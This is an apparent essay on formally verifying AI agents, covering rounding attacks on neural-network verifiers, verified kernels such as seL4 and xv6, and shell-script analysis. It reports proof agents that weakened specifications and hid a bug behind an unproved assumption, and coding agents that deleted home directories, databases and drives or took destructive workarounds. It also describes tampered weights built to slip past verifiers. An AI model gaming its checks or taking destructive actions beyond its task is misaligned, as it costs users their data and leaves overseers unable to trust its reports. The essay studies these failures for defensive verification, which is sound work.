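### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Nearly all of these proofs are about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. Computers round their calculations to floating-point numbers, so the network they run computes a slightly different function.

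Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that rounding can change a network's output by as much as an attacker likes. Their simplest method uses a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the 1 is lost in rounding and the answer is 0. They built this unit into a network that reads handwritten digits and used it to switch the network's behaviour. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other.

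Other versions of the switch responded to the order in which the computer adds numbers. One of these networks failed almost completely when a graphics processor handled images one at a time, but worked normally when the same software handled them in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier set-ups on their networks. All ten missed both the precision switch and the most difficult order switch, although that order switch never activated in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

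An attacker has to write these weights deliberately. In a network from ordinary training, rounding errors are usually small, and a wide enough safety margin would cover them. But a developer who downloads someone else's weights can't assume that nobody has tampered with them. Szász and colleagues think practical soundness is possible if the network always runs the same way and the verifier uses exactly the same precision and order of operations. The servers described earlier, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, would therefore make proofs easier as well as outputs repeatable. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

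The same problem arose in the 2026 competition. A verifier may report an input that is only just harmful, and the reference software may then compute a slightly different output for it. Ladner and colleagues accepted such an answer if the output was within 0.0001 of a violation, but did not count it as evidence against another program's proof. They acknowledge that answers this close to the boundary can still depend on software details.

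The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without such a proof, we have to trust the whole verifier, which is far larger than the 300-line proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

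### The objection that weights are intractable

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools. He adds that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers, which ignores rounding, makes the conclusions irrelevant.

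The experiments support his point about scale, since the bounds on GPT-2 cover only single layers of a model with a fraction of a billion parameters. His point about rounding applies to most of the tools people use today, but it is too broad because a verifier that follows the exact arithmetic can avoid the problem.

Omohundro, a leading advocate of formal methods, largely agrees with a leading critic that present methods won't prove a theorem about a large language model's weights. He cites the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) for proofs about simpler networks, but agrees that the approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers. He proposes checking the model's actions instead.

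### Testing and estimating rare outputs

Without a proof, a developer can still try to show that harmful actions are rare. The direct way is to run many trials and count. Suppose each trial has probability p of ending in an irreversible action. The chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a billion, this chance must be under 5 per cent when p = 10⁻⁹, which requires

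N ≈ ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion

clean trials. If each takes ten seconds and a thousand copies of the agent run at once, testing lasts nearly a year. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion. As with a proof, the developer would have to start again after any further training.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. This is the weaker part of the argument, because users change what they ask for and attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. Testing a model on three billion ordinary requests gives almost no evidence about how it will respond to a malicious email that nobody has written yet.

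Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a failure rate by concentrating on inputs where failure is more likely. Suppose one request in a million mentions deleting backups, and the agent mishandles one in a thousand of those, so these failures occur once in a billion requests. A tester can write 10,000 requests about deleting backups, see about ten failures, and multiply the measured rate by one in a million to estimate the overall rate. With ten failures, the standard error is about a third of the estimate, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But if the agent also fails on a kind of request the tester didn't think of, the estimate omits those failures, and the tester can't detect the omission from the data.

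Randomness in the output is easier to deal with, because a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, so nobody has to estimate it by sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the probability that the response to a given prompt passes an automatic check. Its program keeps a tree of partial responses. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished response, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and adds the extended responses to the tree. When a response is complete, the program checks it.

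Suppose that so far the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.90, those that failed have 0.06, and the unfinished ones have 0.04. The true probability of passing must then be between 0.90 and 0.94. The program can stop at any time and the bounds will still be valid. It works on large models because it only runs the network and doesn't have to bound what happens inside it. Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and it took about two minutes per prompt for the longer responses.

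A prompt counted as risky if the probability of passing was provably below 90 per cent. In a test for toxic language with 300 prompts, the program proved this for 279 prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, while random sampling with the same budget proved it for 34. The method can also show that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its answer. In a smaller test on two reasoning models, the reasoning sometimes contained draft code that passed a security check, but the final answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of those cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

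The method is much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. A prompt counts as safe if the probability of passing is at least 90 per cent, which is far too low a threshold for deleting archives. On the toxicity test, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was about 22 percentage points for two of the models. Responses were no longer than 32 tokens, and each bound applies to only one prompt.

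Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take far more computation. The program works through every partial response whose probability is above a chosen cutoff, which was 0.001 in the toxicity test. The probabilities of all partial responses of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can be above that cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a billion, there could be nearly a billion at every length. Even then, the bound might not be low enough, because the responses below the cutoff could have a combined probability far above one in a billion.

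## What verified operating systems specify and what they cost

To prove anything about an agent on a computer, we need a formal description of the computer, and so far we have assumed that one can be written. A few research groups have written such descriptions for small operating systems and proved that the code matches them. Their work gives some idea of how long a description has to be, how much work it takes to write, and how much of an agent's environment it covers.

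### seL4 and Hyperkernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Other programs use its services through requests called system calls. seL4 was the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that the first version of the proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years, which includes designing and writing the kernel. Writing the specification took 7 person-months, according to *OSVBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), so the 11 person-years spent on the proof were almost twenty times as much work.

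Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and showed that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. These proofs assume that the hardware works as described. According to seL4's website, faults may also remain in the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the handling of processor caches, which people have only reviewed by hand. The proof also applies to only one processor core.

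A bigger limitation for proving that no files will be lost is that seL4 has no files. It is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Its specification can express that a program without access to the disk can't reach it, but not that a particular file still exists. To prove that, somebody would also have to specify and verify a file system and a disk driver.

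Hyperkernel, a research kernel from 2017, is closer to a familiar operating system, with about 50 system calls modelled on Unix. Its designers gave every call a finite interface, with no loops or recursion of unlimited length, so that an automatic prover can check each call without a hand-written proof. Li and colleagues describe its two specifications. One gives the next state of the machine for each call. The other lists properties that must always hold, for instance that a page of memory with an owner is not marked as free. The verifier proves that the code matches the first specification, and that

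P(s) ⇒ P(t(s, i))

for every state s and input i, where P is the list of properties and t gives the next state. So P is an invariant. These are the same two pieces that the theorem about an agent needs, an environment model and a safety specification. But Hyperkernel's proof assumes a single processor, and the kernel can't respond to interrupts during a system call.

### The xv6 proof

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) removed most of these restrictions. It verified xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching and that was not written with verification in mind. xv6 runs on several cores and has processes, pipes, a disk driver and a file system that recovers from power failures.

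Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed AI agents in Claude Code to write nearly all of the proof. To describe the computer, they extended an existing formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design, with models of the shared memory, the disk, the serial ports and power failures. The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler.

| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
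|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Work | 11 person-years | Two people and their AI agents, 102 days |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| File system and disk driver | None | Proved |
| Assembly and start-up code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved later | Not proved |

The main theorem is that the console, the text screen where the user types commands, shows only text that a set of rules allows for what the user has typed. This holds for every run that starts with the machine switched off, with the compiled kernel and a given disk. The cores, devices and interrupts may act in any order, and the power may fail at any moment. If the user types "echo hello world", the machine can only reply "hello world" or give one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. If the user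 saves a word to a file and the power then goes off and on again, printing the file must give that word.

Eight cores and several devices can act in too many orders for a proof to check each one. Concurrent separation logic avoids this by giving each part of the machine's state one owner in the proof. Suppose a function takes a lock, adds one to a shared counter and releases the lock. The lock owns the counter while the lock is free. Taking the lock passes ownership to the function, and no other core can touch the counter until the function releases the lock. We can therefore reason about the function as if it ran alone.

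The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its text-search program, grep. One of the kernel bugs affected saved data. If a write to a file failed halfway through, the kernel kept the partly written block in memory but never recorded it in the log that it uses to update the disk. Anyone reading the file would see the new bytes until the kernel reused that memory, and then the old ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this bug when they tried to prove that every write goes through the log. They found another bug while writing the specification. A request to stop process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot in the process table, and the kernel then killed whichever process next used the slot. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but it was strange to have to specify it as intended behaviour.

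### Running an unknown program in a sandbox

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the code of seven ordinary programs, including the shell, which reads the user's commands. Their theorem also covers programs that nobody has examined, as long as the user starts them with a command named seccomp. This command blocks six system calls (open, link, unlink, mkdir, mknod and kill) for the program and every process it starts. The program can still compute, use memory, start other processes, and read and write through the file descriptors (handles to open files, pipes or devices) copied from its parent process.

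One consequence of the theorem is that running any program in this way changes no files, except through inherited file descriptors. In outline, the argument is as follows:

1. An ordinary program runs in user mode, in which the processor lets it reach only its own memory.
2. The proof considers every instruction the program could execute. Each one either leaves the program in user mode with the same limits or hands control to the kernel.
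3. By induction, the program can affect the rest of the machine only by going through the kernel.
4. The kernel refuses the six blocked calls, and without them the program has no way to change a file that it didn't inherit.

This is the closest existing result to the claim that an agent never takes an irreversible action, because it applies to every possible program. A language model is a program whose weights are bytes in its memory, so the result would cover it without anyone analysing the weights. It would also cover a model that an attacker had taken over. In the definition of reversibility, v picks out the part of the state that matters. If v is the contents of every file for which the program has no inherited descriptor, the program cannot change v, so there is no change to v to undo.

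Suppose a user keeps a report and a backup on an xv6 machine and starts an agent in the sandbox with a descriptor for a new, empty file. The agent can write anything to that file, but it can't touch the report or the backup. If the user gives it a writable descriptor for the report instead, it can overwrite the whole report without violating the theorem. The protection therefore depends on which descriptors the user provides. An agent in this sandbox also can't delete, rename or open files, so it couldn't tidy a folder. Letting it delete some files but not others would require a gatekeeper that checks each action.

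A modern language model could not run on this machine, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich left floating-point and vector instructions out of their hardware model. The language model would have to run on another computer and, since the machine has no network connection, send its commands over the serial line to a small program in the sandbox. The result would still hold for that small program, whatever commands it received.

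### What the theorem leaves open

A sandboxed program may keep its access to the console, so it could print a fake prompt or a false message. Once a user starts such a program, the theorem allows any text on the screen until the machine restarts. An agent could claim to have backed up the report and tell the user to delete the original. If the user did so, the sandbox would still have met its specification.

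Outside the sandbox, a user can type `echo xx > /sh`, which replaces the shell program with the text "xx". The theorem then no longer restricts what appears on the console, even after a restart, though it still guarantees that the kernel keeps its own data consistent. In the proof, a counter changes from 0 to 1 when the user first types something outside the supported commands, and it never returns to 0. Every guarantee about the console has the form "either this holds or the counter is at 1".

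Even the supported commands can destroy data. The theorem fully covers `echo new > f`, which replaces the contents of f if the file already exists. The specification accurately describes this loss, and a proof that the operating system is correct establishes that it carries out such commands properly. Ruling out the loss would require an additional safety specification that states which contents must survive.

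The theorem is also purely a safety property, meaning that it limits what the machine may do without requiring it to do anything. A machine that never printed a character would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. They have not proved any liveness property, such as that every process keeps making progress. This matters for reversibility because undoing an action can depend on a restore program, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a program would ever finish.

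They also haven't proved that one process can't learn another's data. Someone who has read a secret can't be made to forget it, so a leak may be as irreversible as a deletion. seL4 does have a confidentiality proof, but it doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of events.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of the xv6 proof includes the proof checker, the RISC-V model, the tool that translates that model into the language of the proof assistant Rocq, a script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's own models of memory and devices. It doesn't include the kernel or the compiler.

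Two of the bugs they found were in this trusted base rather than in xv6. In the RISC-V model, one processor core could restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. They noticed because a property they needed was unprovable. The second bug was in the tool they used to translate the model into Lean when they later moved the proof there from Rocq. In an expression like "A and B", the tool evaluated B even when A was false, which gave wrong results if evaluating B changed something.

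No proof can show that a model of a computer matches the physical machine, so the researchers tested theirs. They wrote 77 short programs and ran them on an emulator, a RISC-V circuit board and a simulated processor, leaving out tests that a platform couldn't support. They then checked whether the model allowed each result and found 35 discrepancies. The one serious discrepancy was that the modeled disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and then had to repair the proof of the disk driver.

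At least one discrepancy remains between the RISC-V model and the emulator. Processors keep recent address translations in a small store called the TLB, and the model fixes its size and layout. The emulator sometimes kept a translation that the model would have discarded. A real machine can therefore do something that the model rules out, so the model under-approximates the hardware in this respect. The proof doesn't strictly cover such a machine, although there is no sign that the difference causes a fault in xv6.

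The compression library lean-zip is a simpler example of how a proved program can fail. AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using a Claude agent to attack a library containing verified code. The agent ran more than 105 million automated tests in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

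One flaw was in the ZIP archive reader, which the proofs did not cover. The header of a 156-byte file can give the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tries to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and crashes. The developers could prevent this kind of failure by extending the proofs to the archive reader.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer stores this sum in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into the reserved memory, which can corrupt other data. More theorems about lean-zip wouldn't have helped, because they all assume that the runtime is correct.

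The proof checker is easier to protect than other parts of a trusted base, such as the runtime. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers list several independent proof checkers written in different programming languages. If one of them wrongly accepted a proof, another would probably reject it. These checkers don't protect against a fault in the runtime when the finished program runs.

### Linux

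Most agents work on much larger systems than xv6. Klaus (2026), in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, reports that the Linux kernel contains more than 90,000 lines of Rust code, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. That implies roughly 45 million lines in total, nearly 7,000 times as many as xv6.

The xv6 proof cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers and the researchers' time. Linux has about 7,000 times as much code, so at the same cost per line its subscriptions would cost about $20 million, which a large company could easily afford. But Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If Linux's specification were also 7,000 times as long as xv6's, the subscriptions would cost around $140 billion. Dividing the system into separate modules reduces this, at best by a factor equal to the number of modules. These calculations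 are crude, but they show that the cost of verifying Linux depends heavily on whether people can specify its parts separately.

A proof about Linux would also have to keep up with a new version every nine or ten weeks, though this may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The xv6 proof is about the compiled kernel, so almost any edit to the source code moves addresses throughout and breaks proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof to a new version of the source 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code included an extra check, which also changed the specification.

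Drivers are harder to verify because somebody has to model the device each one controls. Kaashoek and Zeldovich modelled a serial port, a disk controller and an interrupt controller, and found mistakes in all three models when they tested them. Linux supports thousands of devices, and its drivers can be long. Heiser compares two drivers for the same Ethernet controller, one with 4,775 lines in Linux and one with 569 lines in LionsOS, a system built on seL4. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, which seL4 isolates from the rest of the system. This takes much less work than verifying the driver, but a faulty disk driver could still lose any data that passes through it.

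Current proofs about Linux itself are much narrower. Klaus describes one about Binder, the part of Android's kernel that carries messages between apps and system services. Apps can send Binder any bytes, so it is a natural target for attackers. The theorem is that, for every input, the code that decodes these messages returns either a valid object or an error and never crashes the kernel.

Tools translated the Rust code into Lean for this proof, but they couldn't handle one of its data structures. The team replaced that structure with a plain array of 40 bytes and added automatic checks that the layout matched the original, so the theorem covers a slightly altered version of the code. It also depends on one unproved assumption about the sizes of data types.

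Klaus's team chose the property by asking Binder's maintainer what would be worth proving. The maintainer also wanted a proof that Binder later cleans up exactly the objects it has translated, but the team hasn't finished that one. Even with both proofs, nobody would have a specification of what Linux does to files. The team also ran the rest of the kernel's Rust code through the first stage of translation, and 27 of the 28 failures had the same cause. More proofs of this kind should therefore be possible soon, but 99.8 per cent of Linux is not written in Rust.

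### Which costs have fallen

Two people using AI took 102 days to verify a system with more features than seL4. That is at most 204 person-days, or about a twentieth of the 11 person-years spent on seL4. Andrew Dickson, who also objects that proofs are about simplified representations of the world, argues that AI is unlikely to help much with formal modelling until it is too late, but for the proofs themselves, this evidence from 2026 is strongly against him. AI doesn't deserve all the credit, because the two could build on logical tools that didn't exist when the seL4 project began. But they doubt that human engineers would have been willing to repair all the proofs after every recompilation.

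Other projects report similar reductions in the work of writing proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI prover that proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems it was tested on. An earlier system proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. Lean's developers describe a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

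The largest example is from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, about ten times the length of the xv6 proof. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could have read the proof in that time, but anyone who trusts Lean's standard definitions and the checker can accept the result without reading it. The hypothesis takes only a line or two to state using those definitions, and mathematicians have known what it means since 1859.

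The xv6 theorem is much harder to understand. Not counting the proof, its statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and another 21,212 lines for the RISC-V processor model, which together are almost four times as long as the kernel. People have to read and agree on these definitions because the proof checker can't verify that they describe the right computer or the right behaviour.

The agents on the project were also less reliable at stating what to prove than at proving it. Early on, they sometimes changed a function's specification to make it easier to prove. When one agent couldn't verify a function that contained a bug, it altered the xv6 code and added an unproved assumption that hid the problem.

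Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to archive the notes for finished tasks, and it replied that one task was not finished. The proof checker had accepted the theorem about surviving a crash because its proof was valid, but the theorem assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, rather than with whatever was on the disk when the power failed. It therefore did not show that a user's files would survive. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

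Li and colleagues tested whether language models can write specifications for Hyperkernel's system calls. The best model got 55.1 per cent right, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do much better. Their decision to have the models write only the description of each call, and to keep the list of required properties fixed, is still relevant. If a model had written both, it might have passed the check only because its list was too weak to catch its mistakes.

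Dickson's argument is therefore stronger for the statement than for the proof, though errors in a statement are easier to find when proofs take little work. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they had an agent try to prove it, expecting it to fail, then looked at where it got stuck. This method can find specifications that are inconsistent or too weak for the rest of the proof, but it can reveal a missing requirement only if a later theorem depends on it.

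Proving a theorem about a larger system can reduce what people have to trust. A verification engineer who writes as Structure and Guarantees explains that a complicated component may belong to a system whose overall purpose is simple to state. The component's specification then becomes an internal step of the proof, and a mistake in it either makes the larger proof fail or doesn't affect the overall result. In the xv6 project, this kept about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions out of the final statement. For an agent, the equivalent would be a theorem about the user's files rather than about each system call. People would still need to read the theorem's statement carefully, since the rules for what xv6's console may show take 1,591 lines for only five supported commands.

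## What a specification of the environment leaves out

The xv6 theorem describes one small machine with no network connection. Most agents run on laptops and servers that hold years of somebody's work, and several have deleted such work. For each loss, we can ask which formal property would have ruled it out, and whether an agent that obeyed that property could still have done its job.

### Deletions on real computers

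In July 2026 users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the new model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The agent had run `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents without moving them to the Trash.

Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, described the most common cause in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The model tries to set up a temporary directory by changing HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, and then deletes the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happens when the user has given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions.

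Suppose an agent sets HOME to /tmp/work in one shell and later runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in another. The second shell never received the new setting, so it expands `$HOME` to the user's real home directory. The command's text is the same whether it deletes scratch files or the user's home directory.

Codex checks the text of commands. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists patterns that Codex's detector blocks, including `rm -rf $HOME`, and reports that OpenAI added more forms of the command on 16 July. Blocking this command protects the home directory, but it also prevents the clean-up that the model intended when HOME points to the temporary directory. A better property would restrict the effects of commands, allowing the agent to delete only files that it created during the task. That would have saved the home directories and still allowed the clean-up.

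The developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live production database to the same model. eWeek describes his screenshot, in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Tests of this kind often empty the tables first so that every run starts from the same data, which is correct behaviour on a test database. A property that protects every database would block these tests. To allow them, the specification has to identify the production database and protect only that one, but the only difference a program can detect between two databases can be an address in a settings file.

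Some tasks require deleting files. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to delete the unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex instead began deleting files all over the C: drive, and about 700 gigabytes were lost. The user noticed only when errors appeared for files Codex had no permission to remove. A ban on deletion would have prevented this, but Codex could not then have done what the user asked. A rule against changing anything outside the project folder would have allowed the task and protected the rest of the drive, though not the necessary files inside the folder.

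The oddest case began with a request to read some logs. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, reconstructs it from a user's bug report of August 2026:

1. The user asked Codex to look through the records of earlier sessions.
2. Codex wrote a command that gave the shell a record file in the place where the shell expects a program, so the shell began to execute the file.
3. The record started with the model's own safety instructions, which included examples of forbidden commands between backticks.
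4. A shell runs whatever stands between backticks. One of the examples was `rm -rf $HOME`.

Nobody had attacked the machine, and the model had not decided to delete anything. The task was only to read, so the property "no existing file changes" would have ruled out the loss without blocking anything the user had asked for. A read-only sandbox could enforce that property, but Vaughan writes that this command never passed through Codex's sandbox.

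Other companies' models have made similar mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes a command from Anthropic's Claude Code that listed three project folders and `~/`, the home directory, for deletion. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up after his agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the model deleted his data folder while testing the script. The test ran on his real files, and a rule confining it to dummy folders would have had no drawback.

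A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, damaged a server that its owner had asked it to reboot. lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, puts the cost at more than $10,000. (systemd is the program that starts everything else on most Linux machines.) A rule against changing installed software would have ruled out the damage, but the request itself would have violated a rule against interrupting running programs, because a reboot stops all of them. The owner presumably wanted the same services to come back afterwards. That is a liveness property, and the xv6 proof does not include properties of that kind.

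| Request | Loss | Property that excludes it | Does it block the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding work that needs a temporary directory | Home directory | Delete only files created during the task | No |
| Work on a project with a live database | Database contents | Delete nothing from the production database | No, if the tests have their own database |
| Delete unneeded project files | Files across the drive | Change nothing outside the project folder | No |
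| Read old session records | Home directory | Change no existing file | No |
| Reboot a server | Start-up software and containers | Change no installed software | No |

Each property is short and allows the requested work, but no single one suits every request. "Change no existing file" rules out deleting project files, and "change nothing outside the project folder" doesn't protect a database inside the project. A person or program has to read the request and then choose the property.

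These are mostly users' own accounts, and they don't show how often such losses happen. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux called them extremely rare. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI's system card warns that the model may find a destructive way round an obstacle instead of asking the user, and that instructions to be especially persistent make this worse.

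### Why the effects of a shell command are hard to predict

To enforce any property in the table, a checker has to work out what a command will do before it runs. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) gives several reasons why this is difficult in the Unix shell, which most coding agents use to issue commands.

A shell script mostly calls other programs, whose code it doesn't contain. Before each call, the shell also expands the command, replacing variables with their values, patterns such as `*.txt` with lists of files, and commands in backticks with their output. It then splits the result at the spaces, so if X holds the folder name "my path/", `rm $X` tries to delete "my" and "path/" instead. All of this depends on the state of the machine at that moment. Almost any command can also fail, and the script usually carries on when one does.

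A 2015 bug in the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store, combined several of these problems. One line was meant to find the folder that contained the updater:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

Here `$0` is the name under which the user started the script, such as `/opt/steam/update.sh`, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, leaving `/opt/steam`. The script enters this folder and, if that succeeds, stores its location in `STEAMROOT`. Hundreds of lines later, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` empties the folder before the new version goes in.

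If the user starts the script from inside its own folder, $0 can be just update.sh. There is no slash to remove, so the script tries to enter a folder called update.sh, which doesn't exist. STEAMROOT is then empty, and the last command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete.

### How SaSh models a script

Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, a tool that finds such bugs without running the script. It uses symbolic execution, which works through the script with symbols in place of unknown values and records what each path implies about those values.

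Its environment model combines a map of paths with a library of short, handwritten specifications for commands. The map labels each path as a file, a directory, deleted or unknown, and records whether the script has read the file. Under the specification for `rm -rf x`, x must be a directory or a file that the script has already read, and x is deleted if the command succeeds. Tracking which files have been read helps catch silent losses, such as when a script moves one file to x.txt and then overwrites it by moving another file there.

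SaSh analyzes the Steam script separately for the case where entering the folder succeeds and the case where it fails. In the failure case, it records that STEAMROOT is empty, then uses a solver to determine that the deleted paths could include a critical one, such as the root of the disk. The deletion comes 342 lines after the attempt to enter the folder, with 83 branching points between them. That is too many to explore every path, so SaSh begins with the branches that contain destructive commands. It found the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds and gave no such warning for a corrected version that first checks whether STEAMROOT is empty.

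To limit the work further, SaSh tracks only how an unknown string begins, how it ends, and how many pieces the shell might split it into. This is enough to show that `rm -rf /usr/$1` is risky, because a space in the unknown part would turn one target into several.

| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, of 116 in 61 real scripts | 115 | 42 |
| Bugs found in reworded versions of scripts, of 42 | 42 | 0 |
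| Warnings that persisted after the bug was fixed | 0 | 7 |

ShellCheck, the standard tool for checking shell scripts, looks for suspicious patterns in the text. The reworded scripts do exactly the same things as the originals, apart from small changes in the text such as moving a slash from one line to another. Lazarek and colleagues chose scripts whose bugs ShellCheck had found in the original wording, so its score of zero on the reworded versions shows that small changes in wording can defeat text patterns. A list of forbidden patterns like the one in Codex has the same weakness, and an agent's commands vary in wording all the time.

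SaSh found 97 of the 116 bugs within a second. It also found 70 new ones in 44 open-source projects, including some that could destroy data, and the maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. The absence of false alarms means only that SaSh stopped warning about a documented bug once somebody had fixed it.

### Why SaSh's silence is not a proof

SaSh is a tool for finding bugs, and it leaves out many things that could go wrong. It treats commands as successful unless the script itself checks for failure. It normally follows a loop for only three iterations. If a script calls a program that has no specification, SaSh treats the program as having no effects. An agent could therefore write a small Python program that erases a folder and call it from the shell, and SaSh would not report the deletion.

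A sound checker would have to assume the opposite, that an unknown program may do anything. Lazarek and colleagues considered this cautious approach and rejected it. They argue that nearly every script is dangerous in some peculiar environment, so a tool that warned about every possibility would flag almost every part of every program. Even with the corrected Steam script, for instance, a user could start the updater under a name that makes it empty /home.

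A proof about an agent has less freedom to ignore unusual environments, because an attacker may create one. But while SaSh analyses a script that must work on many machines, a checker running alongside an agent can look up the current value of STEAMROOT or HOME on the agent's machine. This fills in most of the unknown values, at least until another process changes them.

### The user's wishes as part of the specification

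The one bug that SaSh missed was in debootstrap, a script that installs the Debian operating system into a folder. When a user asked it only to print a list of required packages, it printed the list and then deleted the folder that the user had named. SaSh could report this if Lazarek and colleagues told it to protect every folder that a user names, but it would then produce many false warnings, because scripts often delete such folders on purpose. The sequence of effects on the disk is the same in both cases, so whether the deletion is a bug depends only on what the user expected.

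The same is true of "delete the unnecessary files". No fact about a file's contents makes it unnecessary, so even with a perfect model of the environment, the proof can hold while the language model deletes the wrong file. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that verifies software for clients, argues that most software is similarly hard to specify. If hostile aliens demanded a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, humanity could produce one with enormous effort because people know what a compiler should do, but nobody could say what to prove if the aliens demanded a verified web browser.

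In Galois's experience, clients usually have too many specifications rather than none. The manuals, slides, tests and the existing program's behavior contradict one another. When the verifiers point out a conflict, the client often replies that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part months ago.

Even PDF, which has a published standard and is read by countless programs, is hard to specify completely. Users blame the program when a document won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years on a formal description of the format for DARPA, the US military's research agency. With it, they could classify some documents in a large real-world collection as clearly good and some as clearly malicious, but they couldn't classify most of them. The finished specification doesn't match what real PDF readers do or settle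 what they should do.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the corrupted PDFs in a folder. A file that one program rejects may open in another, so there is no agreed formal definition of "corrupted" that a proof could use.

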